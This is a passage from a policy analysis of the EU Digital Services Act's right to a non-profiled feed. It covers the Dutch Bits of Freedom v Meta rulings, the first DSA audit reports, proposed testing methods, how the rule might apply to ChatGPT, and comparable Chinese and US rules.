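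Low use of a hidden option would also be weak evidence of low demand. A Dutch court case makes it possible to separate the effect of the design from demand, because Meta had to make its option easier to find and keep in the Netherlands but not elsewhere in the EU. If Meta published how many people used the option in the Netherlands and Belgium before and after the change, comparing the two countries would show how much the old design had reduced use.

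### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organization, brought the case in Amsterdam after Meta refused to change its apps. In April 2025 it had joined other groups in a complaint to the Irish regulator that supervises Meta. It sued under a fast procedure for urgent cases and wanted a ruling before the Dutch parliamentary election on October 29, 2025. Bits of Freedom (2025) pointed out that social media are a major source of news for many people, especially the young.

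Facebook and Instagram both had a chronological feed, but people had trouble finding it. On Instagram it was behind the app's logo, and on Facebook it was in a separate menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. EDRi adds that Facebook labeled it "Feeds" without explaining what that meant. Users who chose the chronological feed were returned to the profiled one when they closed the app or just moved to another part of it.

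On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on both points. It found that the option was not directly and easily accessible in several places, including the Facebook home page and the short-video sections of both services. It also found that resetting the choice broke Article 25 of the DSA, which bans manipulative design. The court reasoned that people who select a chronological feed have made a deliberate decision, that they don't decide to reverse it by opening another section of the app, and that having to choose again every time would wear them down.

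The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to find for Dutch users. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, reports that Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it fundamentally disagreed with the ruling. A spokesperson told AFP, in a story that SpaceDaily carried, that the company had already made substantial changes to comply with the DSA and had told Dutch users how to avoid personalization.

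Bits of Freedom also complained about functions missing from the chronological version. For example, people had to return to the profiled feed to read their direct messages. The court did not decide this point, and DLA Piper explains that Bits of Freedom had not asked for an order on it. The missing functions matter for a baseline because people who leave a chronological feed to read their messages may appear to prefer the profiled one.

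Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, and argued that any order should end with the election. Fabbri takes the two arguments together as a sign that Meta never intended to comply. That inference is too strong, since lawyers often make alternative arguments that are inconsistent with each other, but Meta's time estimate did turn out to be wrong.

Meta appealed and asked to postpone the order until January 31, 2026. In *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd. against Stichting Bits of Freedom* (2025), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal recorded Meta's argument that the work affected the core of both services and needed privacy checks, testing and approval from Apple and Google. The court accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry more risk. On October 28, the day before the election, it suspended the order until December 31, so the voters the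 case was meant to help still had the old design when they went to the polls.

Meta introduced the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the first ruling. It said that around 4 percent of users would have to wait until mid-March because of technical faults. (That is the share still waiting for the new design, and not the share who used a chronological feed.)

Meta withdrew its main objections just before the appeal hearing on January 26. It still disagreed with the finding that Facebook and Instagram had broken the DSA, but said it would contest that finding in full proceedings instead of in the appeal. The remaining dispute was mostly about urgency and penalties, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's March 10 judgment in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd. versus Stichting Bits of Freedom* (2026).

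The court upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty for failing to comply from €5 million to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, penalties would reach the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50. The judgment does not settle whether Meta owed anything for the first days of January or for the users who were still waiting. The court ordered Meta to pay only legal costs of €4,697.

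Bits of Freedom also argued, unsuccessfully, that a small downward arrow beside the words "For You" was too obscure a way to reach Instagram's non-profiled feed. The judges thought it plausible that people recognize the arrow as a menu symbol. That may be true of people who already know there is something to look for. The court had no user test before it, and a simple one would have settled the question.

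In May 2026 Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, Fabbri reports. The court will decide whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, without re-examining the facts. The order covers only the Netherlands, even though it rests on EU law. In a written answer to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government stressed that the judge had interpreted existing European rules, not created a stricter national one. If that interpretation is correct, users in the other 26 EU countries have the same right, but someone still has to enforce it there.

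### How the first official auditors tested the option

The DSA also requires very large services to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first published audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three services, and KPMG audited TikTok.

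The auditors tested the choice of recommender system in different ways:

- For YouTube, EY compared what the system recommended before and after a change in the settings, and concluded that the settings influenced the results.
- For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that users could find and change the setting. The two reports were nearly identical.
- For TikTok, KPMG said it could not get enough evidence to determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the period.

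None of these tests would catch the problems that Bits of Freedom and EDRi later described. EY found Meta's control directly and easily accessible, but 15 months after the audit period ended, a court found that in several places it was not. Meta may have changed the design in the meantime. But the check that Solarova and colleagues quote covers only whether people could select and modify the option, so a setting can pass even if it resets an hour later. YouTube's before-and-after test also can't distinguish a useful alternative from an empty screen, because a home page that goes blank has changed too.

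The auditors also left the central question of Article 38 largely untested. They could confirm that an alternative existed, but not whether it had stopped profiling people or only used less data about them. Solarova and colleagues attribute this to the auditors' methods, which accountants developed for financial controls that are supposed to work the same way every day. A recommender, however, can change daily as it learns from new data.

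They also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of the evidence, while the other services received positive ones on evidence that was no more thorough. If regulators take the reports at face value, they will reward the less candid auditor. The study covers only four reports, and its authors saw just the public versions, so EY may have done more than it described.

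As a remedy, Solarova and colleagues propose testing the systems with simulated users. To test the non-profiled option, an auditor could open three accounts in the same country and have two watch cooking videos and the third watch football. After a week, the auditor would turn profiling off on all three and collect their feeds at the same moments. Suppose the two cooking accounts now share 90 percent of their videos, so that a difference of about 10 percent can be treated as noise. If the football account also shares about 90 percent with them, there is no sign that viewing history still affects the feed. If it shares only 60 percent, the option is probably still using that history. For a chronological feed, all three accounts would have to follow the same people.

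Tests with simulated users would detect profiling only if it changed what people see. The EDPB thinks a company is also barred from collecting data for profiling while the non-profiled option is on, for instance to have a better profile ready if the user switches back. These tests can't detect that collection, so auditors would still have to inspect the company's code and stored data.

### From a choice for users to an instrument for auditors

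Even a non-profiled option that works perfectly gives an auditor only one of the two versions needed for a comparison. A user sees one version at a time, and the news has changed by the time she switches. Article 38 doesn't require the company to record what the version she didn't see would have contained.

Logging both outputs would solve this. Each time someone in a random sample opened the profiled feed, the platform would also work out what the non-profiled option would have shown at that moment and store both lists. An auditor could then measure how the lists differ for the same person at the same time, without recruiting volunteers or running fake accounts.

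The EDPB's draft guidelines limit how a platform could log profiled and non-profiled lists for the same person. A platform should have little difficulty producing a non-profiled list for someone who has agreed to profiling. But producing a profiled list for someone who has opted out would mean profiling them, which the EDPB considers unlawful. The logs would therefore have to come from people who use the profiled version, and would leave out those who cared enough to turn it off. The EDPB also says that companies should not keep a history of users' choices. A platform could count how many people have the non-profiled option on each day without keeping such a history, so privacy is a weak reason for keeping usage figures secret.

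Researchers would then need access to the logs. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data to study "systemic risks," such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. They apply through a national regulator and must show that they can keep the data secure. As the General Court explains, a company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets. A simpler route covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, which might include a most-popular list but is unlikely to include a personalized feed. Neither route obliges a company to run a new comparison, so both will help most if platforms have kept the logs.

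Stable settings matter as much to auditors as to users. Before January 2026, a researcher who selected Instagram's chronological feed and then reopened the app could have recorded profiled posts and labeled them as the baseline. The rule that determines what the non-profiled option shows should be stable too. If TikTok stated that its list contained, for example, the most-viewed videos in Germany over the past 24 hours, and announced any change to that rule in advance, an auditor with access to the viewing figures could rebuild the list. Companies would also be less likely to make their baseline more like their profiled feed to narrow the gap between them.

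The Commission has not yet used its powers to fill in such details. According to Solarova and colleagues, the audit rules require evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no more specific standard. Fabbri notes that there is also no official guidance on designing the control that Article 27 requires. He suggests that the Commission may prefer reacting to designs over prescribing one, because companies could easily challenge its technical judgment. Logging two lists would not require the regulator to judge what a good feed looks like.

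### What Article 38 might require of ChatGPT

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms that day, bringing the number of designated services to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

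Published accounts give different dates for the start of ChatGPT's new duties. Companies have four months to comply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) therefore puts the deadline at the end of December, and Slaughter and May puts it in January 2027. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which doesn't fit a four-month period.

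It is less clear what Article 38 will require of ChatGPT. The article applies to search engines that use recommender systems, which select content or decide its order and prominence. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web and picks sources, but many of its answers involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions. It remains unclear whether ordinary chat counts as part of the designated service.

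If Article 38 does cover the answers, the obvious non-profiled option is ChatGPT without memory, which already exists. OpenAI lets people choose an unpersonalized temporary chat, but they have to choose it again for each chat, and the Amsterdam court objected to that kind of repetition. They can also turn memory off for good, but only in the settings, away from where the answers appear. A permanent switch beside the question box would fit the Dutch ruling better than either option.

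It is harder to say whether using earlier messages in the same conversation counts as profiling. If a nurse mentions her job and then asks which companies she might like, ChatGPT may use the first message to answer the second. On a broad reading, this is profiling because it uses personal data to predict her interests. On a narrower reading, ChatGPT has simply responded to what she typed, as a search engine does with a query. The narrower reading seems more practical, because a chatbot that ignored earlier messages would be barely usable.

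Neither reading would entitle her to a plain list of links. An answer from the stateless model is "not based on profiling" even though a language model chose the sources and wrote every sentence. Article 38 could therefore help show what ChatGPT's memory changes, but it would not provide a baseline for the AI-written answer itself.

Other parts of the DSA may do more for auditors. OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, which affects how visible publishers are. Researchers will also be able to request data under Article 40. The German organization AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites by taking away their visitors.

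### Rules in China and the United States

China introduced a similar right before the EU's took effect. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 1, 2022, require services to offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendations off. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels a service uses to describe them. The Chinese right applies whether or not a service has 45 million users. Because companies can choose which of the two options to offer, they have at least as much freedom as under Article 38, so a Chinese option isn't automatically a comparable baseline either.

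US senators introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019 and again in 2021. It would have required large platforms to offer a version that uses only data people have supplied for the purpose, such as search terms and the accounts they follow. This test is clearer than the EU's because it specifies which data a system may use and doesn't depend on whether the system "evaluates" someone. The Senate passed the proposal as part of a children's safety bill in July 2024, but the House did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended.

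State laws have gone further for minors. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent agrees. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law, which requires companies to begin checking users' ages in January 2027. New York's attorney general published draft rules the same month, and that state's law takes effect 180 days after the rules are final. These laws make a non-profiled feed the default for minors, as Schaldemose had proposed for everyone in the EU. They would give researchers many young users without a profiled feed, but those users would be a poor control group for adults, or even for teenagers whose parents had consented.

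### The case against mandates

Amazon made the fullest legal case against Article 38 when it challenged its own designation as a very large platform. It argued that shoppers would struggle to find what they wanted, that small sellers would lose customers to famous brands, and that the rule restricted its freedom to do business and to communicate with customers. In November 2025 the General Court agreed that the rule restricts both freedoms but held that consumer protection justifies the restrictions. Shoppers can switch back to profiled results if they dislike the non-profiled ones.

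The court replied to the argument about small sellers that large companies can make niche products too, and that Amazon could help people find such products with better search filters. It added that harm to sellers would not show that the law had violated Amazon's own freedom to do business. That answers the legal claim, but Amazon may still be right about the effect, because a list of bestsellers favors whoever already sells well.

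The cost is difficult to judge because companies have published so little about it. Amazon and the trade association that supported it complained to the court of complex changes to their computer systems but gave no estimate of the cost. Meta's timeline of six to twelve months shrank to three once it faced penalties. The larger cost may be lost advertising revenue, since people in Meta's 2020 experiment spent about 21 percent less time on Facebook with a chronological feed than with the ranked one. Assuming the same reaction among users who switched, total time would fall by about 0.2 percent if 1 percent of users switched and by about 5 percent if 24 percent did.

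Critics also doubt that many people will use the option. Fabbri, who supports stronger enforcement, ends his account of the Dutch case by asking whether they will. But if few people use it, little advertising revenue is lost, which weakens the objection about advertising. The engineering work costs the same however many people use the option, and it is easier to justify if auditors can use the option too.

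The most serious objection is that simple rules can produce worse feeds. In the 2020 experiment, Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more material from untrustworthy sources, though Meta's emergency measures probably widened the difference in untrustworthy material. The General Court's answer is that people can always switch back. That works for a shopper who can't find a product, but less well for news, because readers may not notice that they are getting more stories from unreliable sites and would then have no reason to switch.
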